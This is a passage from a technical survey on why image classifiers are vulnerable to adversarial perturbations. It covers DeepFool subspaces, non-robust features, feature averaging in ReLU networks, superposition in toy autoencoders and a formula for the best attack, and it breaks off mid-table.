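A perturbation might lie mostly in the curved subspace only because the attack finds that subspace first. Jetley and colleagues therefore confined DeepFool to one subspace at a time by projecting the gradient onto it before each step. In subspaces that contribute little to accuracy, the attack needed much longer perturbations to succeed. The perturbations were shortest in subspaces where a person could still recognise the object in the projected images. Ordinary networks therefore go wrong by responding differently from people to the same parts of the image, rather than by using parts that people ignore. Comparing these subspaces with the directions along which the images themselves vary most would sharpen the result, since anyone can compute those directions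 without a network.

### Removing directions by shrinking the image

If a network classifies images using the same directions that attacks exploit, a defender cannot remove the vulnerability without reducing accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this on AlexNet with 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They shrank and re-enlarged each image before classification, which discards fine detail, and then applied DeepFool perturbations that they had computed for the network without this step. They also tried the same perturbations at several times their original length.

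| Pixels per side after shrinking | Accuracy | Fooling rate at original length | At 5 times the length | At 10 times the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 36.15% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

Shrinking images to 100 pixels weakens the perturbation, but its direction still fools the network. The shrinking lowers accuracy by less than ten points and cuts the fooling rate to 41.65%, but lengthening the perturbation tenfold brings the rate back to 88.3%. The longer perturbation has an average length of about 380, or 1.5% of the image's. By comparison, random vectors of length 2,000 fooled CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, on only 10% of images.

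An attacker who knows about the shrinking step can search for a new perturbation instead of lengthening an old one. Jetley and colleagues restricted DeepFool to the directions that remain after shrinking and again found short perturbations that worked.

### From a shared subspace to a single direction

Jetley and colleagues noticed that strongly curved directions also have steep slopes over a wide range, and that attacks using only gradients point into the curved subspace. They concluded that they might not need the Hessian. They stacked DeepFool perturbations from many images in a matrix and took its singular vectors, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had done. Projecting images onto the top singular vectors gave much the same accuracy curves as projecting onto the most curved directions, and the calculation took little enough compute to use on ImageNet networks.

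The shortcut weakens the claim to prediction, because singular vectors of attacks summarise attacks already computed. They predict something only when applied to other images, as in the test with the 38% fooling rate. They are built from gradients at other images, much like the average gradient that any geometric account has to beat, but unlike that average they keep directions whose sign varies from image to image. The curvature method has a similar limitation, since it uses DeepFool to reach the boundary and gradients to estimate the Hessian. Neither method derives the directions from the training data or the network's weights without computing gradients.

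Knowing the subspace also leaves an attack's direction mostly undetermined. If an attack has 90% of its length in a 100-dimensional subspace, a random direction from that subspace typically has a cosine of only 0.09 with the attack. A single image can also have many attack directions. Around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton and colleagues found at least 50 mutually orthogonal directions that led to a nearby class boundary, and the distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next.

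The method also doesn't single out a direction for a given pair of classes. Ten classes have 45 pairwise boundaries, but Jetley and colleagues computed only ten sets of directions, one for each target class, by averaging over all the classes that the images came from. An attack that turns a deer into a frog therefore gets the same candidate directions as one that turns a truck into a frog. The calculation doesn't explain why diamond stripes should count as evidence for a frog. The cause might be interference between features in the network's latent space, or the stripes might be a real regularity in the training images.

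### Useful features that a small change can flip

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argues that training images contain features that help a classifier's accuracy but can also be exploited by an attacker. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, so a feature need not correspond to a direction in latent space. A feature f is useful if it is correlated with the label y (+1 or −1), meaning that the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within the budget for each image. A useful feature that fails this test is called non-robust, like the many weak inputs in Tsipras and colleagues' example.

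The main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such features. The researchers took each training image, chose a target class, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labeled the altered image with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

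| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target fixed by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, nearly all the labels in the second and third rows look wrong. In the third row, they are wrong in a consistent way, so a network that relied on the visible object would learn to give wrong answers on the test. The network trained on that row still reached more than four times the 10% expected from guessing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and obtained 62.0% and 33.4% for these rows. Faint traces of ordinary visible features may explain a little of the accuracy with random targets, but the consistently wrong labels make that explanation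 unlikely for the third row.

The same work includes a simplified case in which the data fully determine the attack direction. Two classes have normally distributed inputs with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, and the best classifier has the weights Σ⁻¹μ. If μ = (1, 0.1) and the two inputs are independent with variances of 1 and 0.01, the weights are 1 and 10, and an average member of the first class scores 2. An attacker can bring that score to zero by shifting the first input by 2 or the second by 0.2. The ℓ2 attack therefore points almost entirely along the second input, although the class means differ ten times as much in the first. Training against ℓ2 attacks reduces the classifier's reliance on such low-variance inputs and turns the attack direction towards the difference between the class means.

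These features match the shared directions that Jetley and colleagues found, but imperfectly. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) ran the same kind of tests with universal perturbations. Networks trained on them did better than chance but substantially worse than networks trained on ordinary adversarial perturbations, so the perturbations that work on most images carry less of the information that helps classify new images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. That would help explain why DeepFool works best in subspaces where people can still recognise the object.

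### Whether the data alone fix the direction

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a feature can be useful for one kind of training without being very informative about the image. They built one dataset containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones, then trained networks on each in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three used images without labels, training the network to match altered copies of an image, fill in hidden patches or remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from natural images.

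On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. They also found that attacks carry over poorly between networks trained in different ways.

The ratios could be low even if the information is present, because a network trained to fill in patches is rewarded for predicting pixels, and a signal that changes the pixels only slightly adds little to that reward. The objection still matters for predicting attacks. If two networks trained on the same photographs have different weaknesses, a prediction has to account for the training method as well as the data.

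Li and colleagues also argue that vulnerability has a source outside the data, because networks trained normally on robust features remain easy to attack. Crawford and colleagues found that such a network kept 2.0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 per pixel, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. But most of the successful attacks still exploited features of the data, which suggests to them that the supposedly robust images contain non-robust features.

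To tell the two kinds of attack apart, Crawford and colleagues attacked one network and ran the altered images through four others, trained identically from different random starting weights. They measured how far the average output of the four moved, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the attack depends on a peculiarity of the first network. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, 64% of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.1. The share was 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

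They also repeated the relabelling experiment with attacks designed to leave the other four networks' answers unchanged. The new networks reached only 11.3% and 7.8% accuracy, roughly what guessing would give. An attack can therefore succeed without adding anything useful about the target class. For larger budgets, the training data may be enough to predict much of an attack's direction, but for the smallest budgets, predicting it would often require the weights of the network being attacked.

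## Attack directions derived from clusters in the training data

For one kind of artificial data, an attack direction can be predicted from the training data alone. *Feature Averaging*, by Li, Pan, Lyu and Li, gives the most detailed account. It proves that gradient descent makes each hidden neuron respond to an average of several features, although the same network could use a separate neuron for each. A small perturbation against that average then changes the network's answer.

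### The data, the network and the theorem

The data form k clusters in a d-dimensional input space. Each cluster's centre is a vector μ of length √d, at right angles to all the other centres. An input is a randomly chosen centre plus normally distributed noise with variance 1 in every coordinate, so the noise vector is about as long as the centre. Each cluster belongs entirely to the positive or the negative class, and the training labels give only the class, not the cluster.

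The network has one hidden layer. A hidden neuron with weights w and bias b outputs ReLU(w · x + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Half of the neurons add to the network's score and the other half subtract from it, and the sign of the score determines the predicted class. The theorem assumes the following:

- The centres are exactly orthogonal and equally long, and the ratio of positive to negative clusters lies between 1/c and c for some constant c.
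- The dimension d is at least of order k¹⁰. The number of training examples is at least of order k⁷ and at most exp(O(log² d)).
- The number of hidden neurons is proportional to k.
- Training changes the hidden weights and biases but leaves the output weights fixed.
- Training is gradient descent on the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ʸᶠ), where y is the label and f the score. The step size η is at most of order 1/d², and the starting weights and biases are random with variance of order η/k⁵ or less.
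- Training lasts for at least about 1/η steps and at most about exp(√k), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

With probability approaching 1, the weights of every positive neuron then satisfy

w ≈ λ · (sum of the positive centres) / d

where λ grows roughly as the logarithm of the training time. The negative neurons have the same form with the negative centres, and all biases stay close to zero. The network classifies almost every new input correctly, but an ℓ2 budget of order √(d/k) reduces its robust accuracy almost to zero.

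The powers of k make the proof easier and may not be the smallest possible. With a constant of 1, the condition on d would require ten billion dimensions for ten clusters.

The averaging comes from how gradient descent updates the weights. Each step adds to a neuron's weights a multiple of every training input that activates it. Because the starting weights are tiny, one step makes every positive neuron active on every positive training input. From then on, all the positive neurons receive the same updates from those inputs, so nothing makes one of them specialise in a single cluster. The clusters' contributions to the weights also stay balanced, because inputs from a cluster the network fits less well have a larger loss gradient and change the weights more.

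### An example with a hundred clusters

Suppose d is 10,000 and k is 100, with 50 clusters in each class. These values are far outside the range the proof covers, but they illustrate the geometry. Each centre has length 100, and any two centres are about 141 apart. If we ignore biases and set λ to 1, a positive neuron's response at a positive centre is 1 and a negative neuron's response there is 0.

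The sum of the 50 positive centres has length 707, so a step of length s against it lowers the positive response by 707s/10,000. The response reaches zero at

s = √(2d/k) ≈ 14

This step subtracts 2% of every positive centre. The input keeps 98% of its own centre, but the other 49 centres now contribute −2% each, for a total of −98%, which cancels it.

The score is then zero, and the attacker still has to make it negative. A better direction also adds the negative centres:

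δ ∝ −(sum of the positive centres) + (sum of the negative centres)

Along this direction, changing the input by 1% of each centre is enough to reach the boundary. This step has length √(d/k), or 10. The noise in an ordinary input is ten times as long, but it typically changes the positive response by only 0.07.

*Feature Averaging* constructs a much more robust network, which withstands perturbations of up to √d/3, or 33 here, on almost all inputs. The midpoint between two centres of opposite classes is about 71 from each, so no classifier that gets both centres right can withstand all perturbations longer than that at both. The best attainable radius is therefore of order √d, which is larger than √(d/k) by a factor of √k.

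The theorem is weak when there are few clusters, because the attack in its proof has length 2(1 + c)√(d/k). This length is 40 in the example, but it would be 70 for ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, where the centres are only 78 apart.

### Why orthogonal centres do not protect the network

The centres don't overlap at all, so the weakness can't come from crowded directions in the data. There are also enough dimensions and neurons to represent each centre separately. Feature averaging and superposition are therefore different sources of weakness.

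However, giving each centre its own neuron is not enough. The table compares three networks in the example above, starting from a positive centre.

| Hidden neurons | Length at which the score can turn negative |
|---|---|
| Each responds to the average of its side, no bias | 10 |
| Each responds to one centre, no bias | 14 |
| Each responds to one centre, with a bias that removes responses below half strength | 71 |

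Without a bias, an attacker can add 2% of every negative centre, and 50 weak responses together outweigh one strong one.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) uses a similar comparison to explain why training favours the less robust kind of network. A neuron that subtracts a threshold needs larger weights to produce the same response at its own centre. Gradient descent tends towards small weights for a given score on the training data, which favours neurons without a threshold.

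### How the result developed

Vardi and colleagues started with individual training points instead of clusters. They used a known result about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The result involves the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Once the network classifies all training points correctly, its weights converge in direction to a point that satisfies this problem's KKT conditions, the first-order conditions for an optimum.

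If the training points are nearly orthogonal, every two-layer ReLU network that meets these conditions is provably vulnerable along the sum of the training points, each multiplied by its label. The same vector, with its sign chosen according to the point's class, works on every training point and on networks of any width. For n training points in d dimensions, its length is of order √(d/n) when the classes are reasonably balanced. The theorem covers only attacks on the training points and requires that there be roughly d or fewer of them.

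Their experiments went beyond that limit. They trained networks on up to d¹·⁵ random points in d dimensions, with d from 100 to 1,000. A perturbation much shorter than √d still changed the answers for all the points classified correctly by nearly the smallest margin, which made up at least 92% of each training set. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons had almost no effect on the perturbation length needed.

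*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the proof to clusters and to new inputs. The training set can be much larger than d, the cluster centres need only be nearly orthogonal, and training changes both layers. The attack direction is the sum of the centres, each multiplied by its label. The proof also shows that the same networks classify new inputs correctly, so the vulnerability doesn't come from overfitting. However, the proof doesn't describe the weights, and *Feature Averaging* points out that the KKT conditions hold exactly only after infinitely long training.

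Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that, with small starting weights, the neurons of a ReLU network line up with the class averages. They expected neurons to line up with single centres instead if the activation function raised the ReLU output to a power of 3 or somewhat more. With a power of 3, a response of 0.01 becomes 0.000001, so many weak responses add up to almost nothing. They proved how robust each network would be if it had the conjectured weights, with radii that correspond to 10 and 71 in the example. For training, they proved only that neurons tend towards these directions in the early phase, on a dataset consisting of just the centres.

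Their simulations supported the conjecture on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. *Feature Averaging* later proved the part about ordinary ReLU networks, but with the output layer fixed.

### Comparing the prediction with the gradient

This theory predicts the attack direction without using the input or computing a gradient. It also doesn't require knowing which inputs belong to which cluster. If both classes have the same number of clusters, the signed sum of the cluster centres points along the difference between the two class averages. This makes the prediction easy to use, but simply comparing the class averages would predict the direction equally well.

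In the worked example, the signed sum can be a better attack direction than the gradient at the input. For about half of the positive inputs, the noise leaves the negative neurons off. The gradient of the score then contains only the positive centres, and its cosine with the signed sum is 0.71. Following this gradient brings the score to zero after a step of about 14, where every neuron is off and the gradient vanishes. Along the signed sum, the score becomes negative after a step of about 11.

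The average gradient over many positive inputs has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the signed sum, so it recovers most of the direction, but only after training. These figures are for identical neurons with no bias. In a real trained network, the neurons would differ slightly and the contrast would be weaker.

### Training on finer labels

*Feature Averaging* proves that, in this setting, the network stops averaging the clusters when the labels distinguish them. The network learns to predict an input's cluster, and it classifies the input as positive if the positive clusters have the higher total probability. Each neuron's weights then approach a single cluster centre, and the network withstands perturbations of order √d. The softmax function replaces the missing bias by letting the largest responses dominate.

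The inputs and their centres stay the same, so the change in robustness comes from what the network learns. However, the guaranteed radius of √d/10 exceeds √(d/k) only when the number of clusters, k, is greater than 100.

Finer labels also don't guarantee a robust network. The paper constructs a network in which each neuron combines its own cluster centre with the sum of all the centres on its side. This network identifies clusters almost perfectly and has a very low loss, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) is enough to make it misclassify. Finer labels therefore improve robustness only if gradient descent finds the robust solution instead.

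### Experiments on artificial data and images

An experiment tested the theory on ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, using networks with ten hidden neurons, 1,000 training examples and 100 training steps. When the clusters were grouped under two labels, each neuron's weight vector had roughly equal cosines with all five cluster centres for its label. With ten labels, each weight vector aligned mainly with one centre. Networks trained on ten labels also had higher robust accuracy than those trained on two as the attack budget for projected gradient descent (PGD) grew.

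Averaging persisted with 50,000 training examples and with centres of unequal length, but it depended on a small step size and small starting weights, as the theorem assumes. The proof by Frei and colleagues doesn't require small starting weights, so the vulnerability may remain even when individual neurons average less neatly. The test of orthogonality was mild because the largest cosine between centres was 0.009, about half the typical size for random directions in that many dimensions.

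Adversarial training on the same data also moved the neurons towards single centres, though less completely than finer labels did. It worked best with a perturbation budget of 40, about half the distance between centres. The resulting network was slightly less robust than the one trained on ten labels.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers merged the ten classes into two groups of five. They took a ResNet18 already trained on these images and replaced its last layer with a small two-layer network of 30 hidden neurons. They used the average activation vector of each class as its cluster centre. The neurons again averaged over five classes when trained on two labels and separated the classes when trained on ten. The clusters may partly reflect the ResNet's earlier training on CIFAR-10, but the researchers found the same pattern using CLIP, a model trained on images and text, whose activation vectors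 for CIFAR-10 images also cluster by class.

They also trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on the two CIFAR-10 groups and on odd versus even handwritten digits from MNIST. To compare networks trained on all ten labels fairly with those trained on two, the researchers summed the logits within each group and used the difference between the sums as the two-class output. The networks trained on ten labels were more robust on both datasets, under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The researchers present the gain as curves over a range of attack budgets, not as a single figure.

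Min and Vidal obtained a related result by changing the activation function instead of the labels. They trained networks with 500 hidden neurons to tell odd from even digits, and raising the ReLU output to a higher power increased robust accuracy. But the neurons didn't learn individual digits, so the result doesn't show that the theory's mechanism caused the gain on real images.

### Beyond two layers

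The proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) proves that many deep networks, including some with residual connections, also converge in direction to KKT solutions. But it doesn't show that these solutions are vulnerable to attacks along class averages, and the proofs' step from KKT solutions to this vulnerability relies on the simple form of a network with one hidden layer.

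The ResNet18 networks trained from scratch show that finer labels can make a deep network more robust. They don't show where the attacks point, because the researchers measured robust accuracy, not the cosine between PGD attacks and a predicted direction. Ten labels also carry more information than two and could improve robustness by changing the features in earlier layers.

In the experiments with a pretrained ResNet18 and CLIP, the averages are directions in latent space, so an attacker would still need the gradients of the earlier layers to turn them into pixel changes.

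## Small autoencoders whose features overlap

The cluster networks had enough dimensions to give each feature its own direction, but training averaged the features anyway. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues linked adversarial attacks to superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

### A network that compresses and rebuilds its input

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. In the version that Elhage and colleagues built, the input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is the strength of one feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the input to m numbers, and the same matrix, transposed, expands them again:

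h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training minimises the sum of the squared differences between x′ and x. Because the inputs are themselves the features, the feature directions are known without a search. Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and WᵀW is the Gram matrix of these directions. The network also reads out each feature along its own direction, so the Gram matrix contains every overlap that matters.

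Without the ReLU, representing more features than the network has dimensions never reduces the loss, because the interference adds more error than the extra features remove. The ReLU can make extra features useful by removing negative interference when only one feature is present, as with the three directions 120° apart. Negative biases let it remove weak positive interference too. Sparser features more often appear alone in an input, so the network represents more of them.

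A feature that the network has learned has a column of length close to 1, and a feature that it ignores has a column of length close to 0. The sum of the squared entries of W, written ‖W‖², therefore roughly counts the learned features. Dividing by m gives the number of features per dimension:

features per dimension = ‖W‖² / m

A value above 1 indicates superposition. The value rises with sparsity but stays at 2 over a wide range, where the features form opposite pairs. The two directions in each pair are exact negatives of each other, so two features share each dimension.

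### Reading an attack off the Gram matrix

Row i of WᵀW shows how much each input contributes to the readout of feature i. In a network without superposition, the row for feature 1 is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), and only feature 1 affects its own readout. With superposition the row looks more like (1, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, …), and an attacker can use the extra entries. For an ℓ2 budget ε, the perturbation that raises the readout most points along the row:

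δ = ε · (WᵀW)ᵢ / ‖(WᵀW)ᵢ‖

The readout then rises by ε times the length of the row. Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions and every overlap has a size of about 0.2, the smallest the Welch bound allows. The row has length √5, or about 2.2, so the attacker can move the readout 2.2 times as far as in a network without superposition. A fifth of the perturbation's squared length goes into the chosen feature, and the rest changes each of the other 99 features by about 0.09ε.

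The number of features per dimension also sets a minimum for this effect. When all the learned directions have length 1, the average squared length of their rows is at least the number of features per dimension, which is 5 here. A network with more features per dimension therefore gives an attacker more leverage, however the directions are arranged.

An autoencoder has no classes, so Elhage and colleagues measured how much an attack harmed the reconstruction. They allowed perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's length. They first searched for attacks with gradient descent, but on very sparse data the output ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time, so the gradient was of little use. They then computed the best perturbation for each feature from the rows of WᵀW and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number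 of features per dimension.

More data would not necessarily remove the weakness, because the network with the lowest loss can still use superposition even with unlimited sparse data.

Feature geometry predicts the direction of this attack. When output i is above zero, the row is the gradient of that output, so the geometry adds no information beyond the gradient. When the output is at zero, the gradient vanishes, but the row still shows which way to push. The weights don't show which feature to attack, so Elhage and colleagues had to try the candidates to find the most harmful one.

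In "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage et al. were hesitant to speculate about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are convincing explanations that don't involve it. They did list what one could predict if superposition fully explained adversarial examples. Robust networks would perform worse, because they would have to represent fewer features, and they might be easier to interpret. Attacks might also transfer between networks if correlations between features largely determine how the features are arranged.

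### Thirty networks and a gradient attack

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, varying the probability that a feature is present from 1 down to 0.1, and kept the budget at 10% of the average input norm.

They changed the attack because the analytic one is the best attack on a single output, while the reconstruction error adds up over all 100. Their attack adds a little noise to the input, to avoid the vanishing gradient, and then takes one ℓ2 step along the gradient of the loss. If the correct output stays fixed at the original x, that gradient is

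∇L = 2 Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)(WᵀW)ᵢ

where the sum runs over the outputs that are above zero. The gradient attack is thus a mixture of the same rows of the Gram matrix, weighted by the errors that the network is already making. Whatever the input, it lies in a subspace with at most 20 of the 100 input dimensions.

Vulnerability again rose with superposition. Gorton and Lewis divided each network's vulnerability by that of a network trained with every feature always present, which has no superposition. When they reproduced the original analytic attack, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. Superposition began when features were present less than about 60% of the time, and denser arrangements replaced the opposite pairs below about 25%.

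The correlation of 0.99 between superposition and vulnerability doesn't settle whether superposition causes the vulnerability. The 30 networks differ only in sparsity, and superposition rises with sparsity. Anything else that rises steadily with sparsity would also correlate strongly with vulnerability.

### Making the network robust and measuring superposition

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, training them to resist attacks should reduce it. Elhage and colleagues briefly tested this by training networks against the analytic attack on a randomly chosen feature. Superposition fell, but eliminating it took attacks as large as 80% of the input norm.

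Gorton and Lewis tested the idea further by adversarially training a second set of networks over the same range of sparsity, giving equal weight to the loss on clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than the ordinary ones. In a detailed comparison of one ordinary and one robust network, the average overlap between different features was about twice as large in the ordinary network. Attacked inputs activated many overlapping features in the ordinary network, but in the robust network they activated about as few as clean inputs did. The researchers suggest that ordinary training minimises average interference and adversarial training minimises worst-case interference, though they offer this as an intuition rather than a derivation.

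*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examines how the reduction happens in networks of the same size, at four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90. The adversarially trained networks dropped more features. Each feature they kept had overlaps with all other features that added up to nearly −1, the total for a feature paired with one pointing in the opposite direction. Elimadi chose these sparsity levels because the difference appears consistently there. Both kinds of training dropped most features on denser data and kept them all on very sparse data.

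A further experiment multiplied 30 of the features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, while ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training removes non-robust features and thereby reduces superposition. The exact match is less surprising given the attack budget of 10% of the average input norm, which is about 1 with these values, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker can overwrite such a feature completely, so representing it adds little to a robust network.

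Outside these toy networks, adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers against PGD attacks. To estimate how many features each layer used, they ran a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations and computed the entropy of the features' shares of total activation. They converted this entropy into an effective number of features, in which rarely used features count for less, and divided that by the number of neurons.

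Adversarial training as much as doubled the number of features on two-class tasks, but reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. Gorton and Lewis had found indirect signs of less superposition in robust versions of the image network ResNet-18, but Bereska and colleagues found that the number of features in the deeper layers of a ResNet-18 increased up to fourfold.

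These results contradict the claim that robustness requires fewer features per dimension. They are compatible with the weaker claim that robustness requires less harmful interference, because a network could hold more features and arrange them so that they interfere less harmfully. The experiments cannot settle whether that happened, because the effective number of features does not measure the angles between them. Bereska and colleagues describe their evidence as a correlation and call for experiments that constrain superposition directly.

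### Why the arrangement matters

Two of the toy results also suggest that the number of features per dimension is not enough to predict vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis found that vulnerability to their gradient attack dips where the features form opposite pairs, even as superposition increases. They also found that adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. They conjecture that some patterns of interference are more vulnerable than others, but leave the reason open.

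A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose all features are absent, the biases are zero, and an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε tries to maximize the total squared error between the output and the original input.

| Arrangement | Features per dimension | Largest rise in one readout | Largest total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four features, each with its own dimension | 1 | ε | ε² |
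| Four features as two opposite pairs, at right angles to each other | 2 | 1.4ε | 2ε² |
| Four features as two identical pairs, at right angles to each other | 2 | 1.4ε | 4ε² |
| Five features spaced evenly around a plane | 2.5 | 1.6ε | 3.3ε² |

The opposite and identical pairs have equally many features per dimension, and their Gram matrices differ only in the sign of the off-diagonal entries. But in an opposite pair, a perturbation that raises one readout lowers the other below zero, and the ReLU sets that one to zero. In an identical pair, the same perturbation raises both readouts, so the error is twice as large.

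A network would not learn identical pairs for unrelated features, but Elhage and colleagues observed the five-way arrangement when they trained a network with five features and two dimensions. In this arrangement, each feature overlaps positively with its two neighbours. Going from opposite pairs to five features raises the number of features per dimension by 25% and the worst-case error by about 63%, although trained networks partly offset the larger error with negative biases.

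The calculation does not fully explain the dip, since features in opposite pairs are still more vulnerable than features with their own dimensions. Vulnerability would fall when the pairs form only if the networks just before that stage had enough positive overlap to be more vulnerable than the pairs. The dip may also depend on the attack, since the correlation of 0.99 under the analytic attack makes a large dip unlikely there.

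The calculation also leaves out the biases, as does the number of features per dimension. A more negative bias keeps an output at zero under a larger push, so adversarial training could make a network more robust by changing its biases. Gorton and Lewis report that robust and ordinary networks trained at the same sparsity had strikingly similar geometries, which makes it harder to attribute the whole difference in robustness to how their features are arranged.

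The arrangement of the features would affect an attack's direction even if vulnerability depended only on the number of features. In an opposite pair, the best perturbation against feature 1 is proportional to (1, −1, 0, 0), and in an identical pair it is proportional to (1, 1, 0, 0). These directions are perpendicular, although both networks have two features per dimension.

### Whether sparsity isolates the cause

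Both groups changed superposition indirectly, by changing how often features occur, which led the network to represent more or fewer of them. As a result, the networks at the two ends of the series were also tested on different inputs, with attacks of different sizes. When the probability that a feature is present falls from 1 to 0.1, the average input contains 10 active features instead of 100, and its length falls from about 5.8 to 1.8. An attack budget of 10% of that length falls from 0.58 to 0.18.

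Gorton and Lewis acknowledge the problem but argue that it biases the experiment against their result. When fewer features are active, fewer output ReLUs are above zero, so an attack has fewer outputs to act on and sparse networks should look more robust. They found that sparse networks were less robust, and they conclude that the experiment probably understates the effect of superposition. The argument is plausible for the number of active outputs, but they did not measure the size of this bias, and the data also changed in ways the argument does not cover.

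Their second answer is stronger. Adversarial training changes superposition while the data stay the same, and vulnerability still rises with superposition among the adversarially trained networks. Comparing an ordinary and a robust network at the same sparsity removes the difference in inputs. But adversarial training rewards robustness directly and can change the biases, the lengths of the columns and the choice of features along with the amount of superposition. Robust networks often do better than their superposition level predicts, which suggests that some other change also contributes.

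A more direct test would keep the data fixed and change the number of dimensions, or set W by hand so that only the angles differ. Stevinson and colleagues control superposition by varying the width of a bottleneck in a small classifier, and they can also calculate the best attack on that classifier.

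## A formula for the best attack on a small classifier

Stevinson and colleagues compare the attacks that PGD finds on their small classifier with a formula for the best one.

### A task whose correct answer can be recomputed

The input has a block of p numbers for each of the k classes, and each number is evidence for its class. In the basic version of the data, the numbers are sparse like the autoencoders' inputs, and each is either zero or a random value between 0 and 1. The correct class is the one with the largest sum. With three classes and two numbers each, the input (0, 0.4), (0.3, 0.3), (0, 0) has sums of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, so class 2 is correct. The researchers call this the argmax task, after the mathematical term for the position of the largest value.

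The same rule applies after a perturbation, so they can add up the blocks again to see whether the correct class has changed. They count an attack as successful only if the network's answer changes and the correct class stays the same.

The network has two layers and no nonlinearity:

h = W_e x

z = W_d h

The encoder W_e compresses the kp inputs to an activation vector h of m numbers, and the decoder W_d turns h into k logits. Column i of W_e is vᵢ, the direction in which input i moves h. Row c of W_d is w_c, the readout direction of class c. Even when m is smaller than k, the trained networks choose the correct class more than 95% of the time.

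They can do this because the data are sparse, and interference does not change which class scores highest when only one class has evidence. If there are six input features, one per class, and each is present 2% of the time, about 95% of non-empty inputs contain evidence for a single class.

Stevinson and colleagues observed that, in the trained networks, inputs in the same block share nearly the same direction, and the readout direction of each class lines up with the direction of its inputs. The Gram matrix of the class directions therefore contains nearly all the overlaps that matter, as it did in the autoencoders.

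### The best direction between two classes

Suppose an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε wants to move an input from class s to class t. The margin to increase is z_t − z_s, which equals (w_t − w_s) · h. A perturbation δ changes h by W_e δ, so it raises the margin by

(w_t − w_s) · W_e δ = g · δ, where g = W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, and it reaches that value only when they point the same way. The margin can therefore rise by at most ε‖g‖, and the perturbation that achieves this is

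δ = ε · g / ‖g‖

This is the formula that Stevinson and colleagues test. The change to input i is proportional to

vᵢ · (w_t − w_s)

The best attack raises an input if the input's direction overlaps more with the readout direction of the target class than with that of the original class. It lowers the input if the reverse is true and leaves it unchanged if the two overlaps are equal. In a network with superposition, the attack usually also changes inputs that belong to other classes.

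The formula also gives the distance to the boundary between the two classes. If the original class leads by m, the shortest perturbation that closes the gap has length m/‖g‖.

### Five classes on a circle

Suppose a classifier has five classes with one input each, a bottleneck of width 2, and class directions of length 1 spaced 72° apart. Its readout directions equal its input directions. To move an input from class 1 to its neighbour, class 2, the attacker subtracts each class's overlap with class 1 from that class's overlap with class 2.

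| Class | Angle | Overlap with class 1 | Overlap with class 2 | Change to the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0.31 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 1 | 0.69 |
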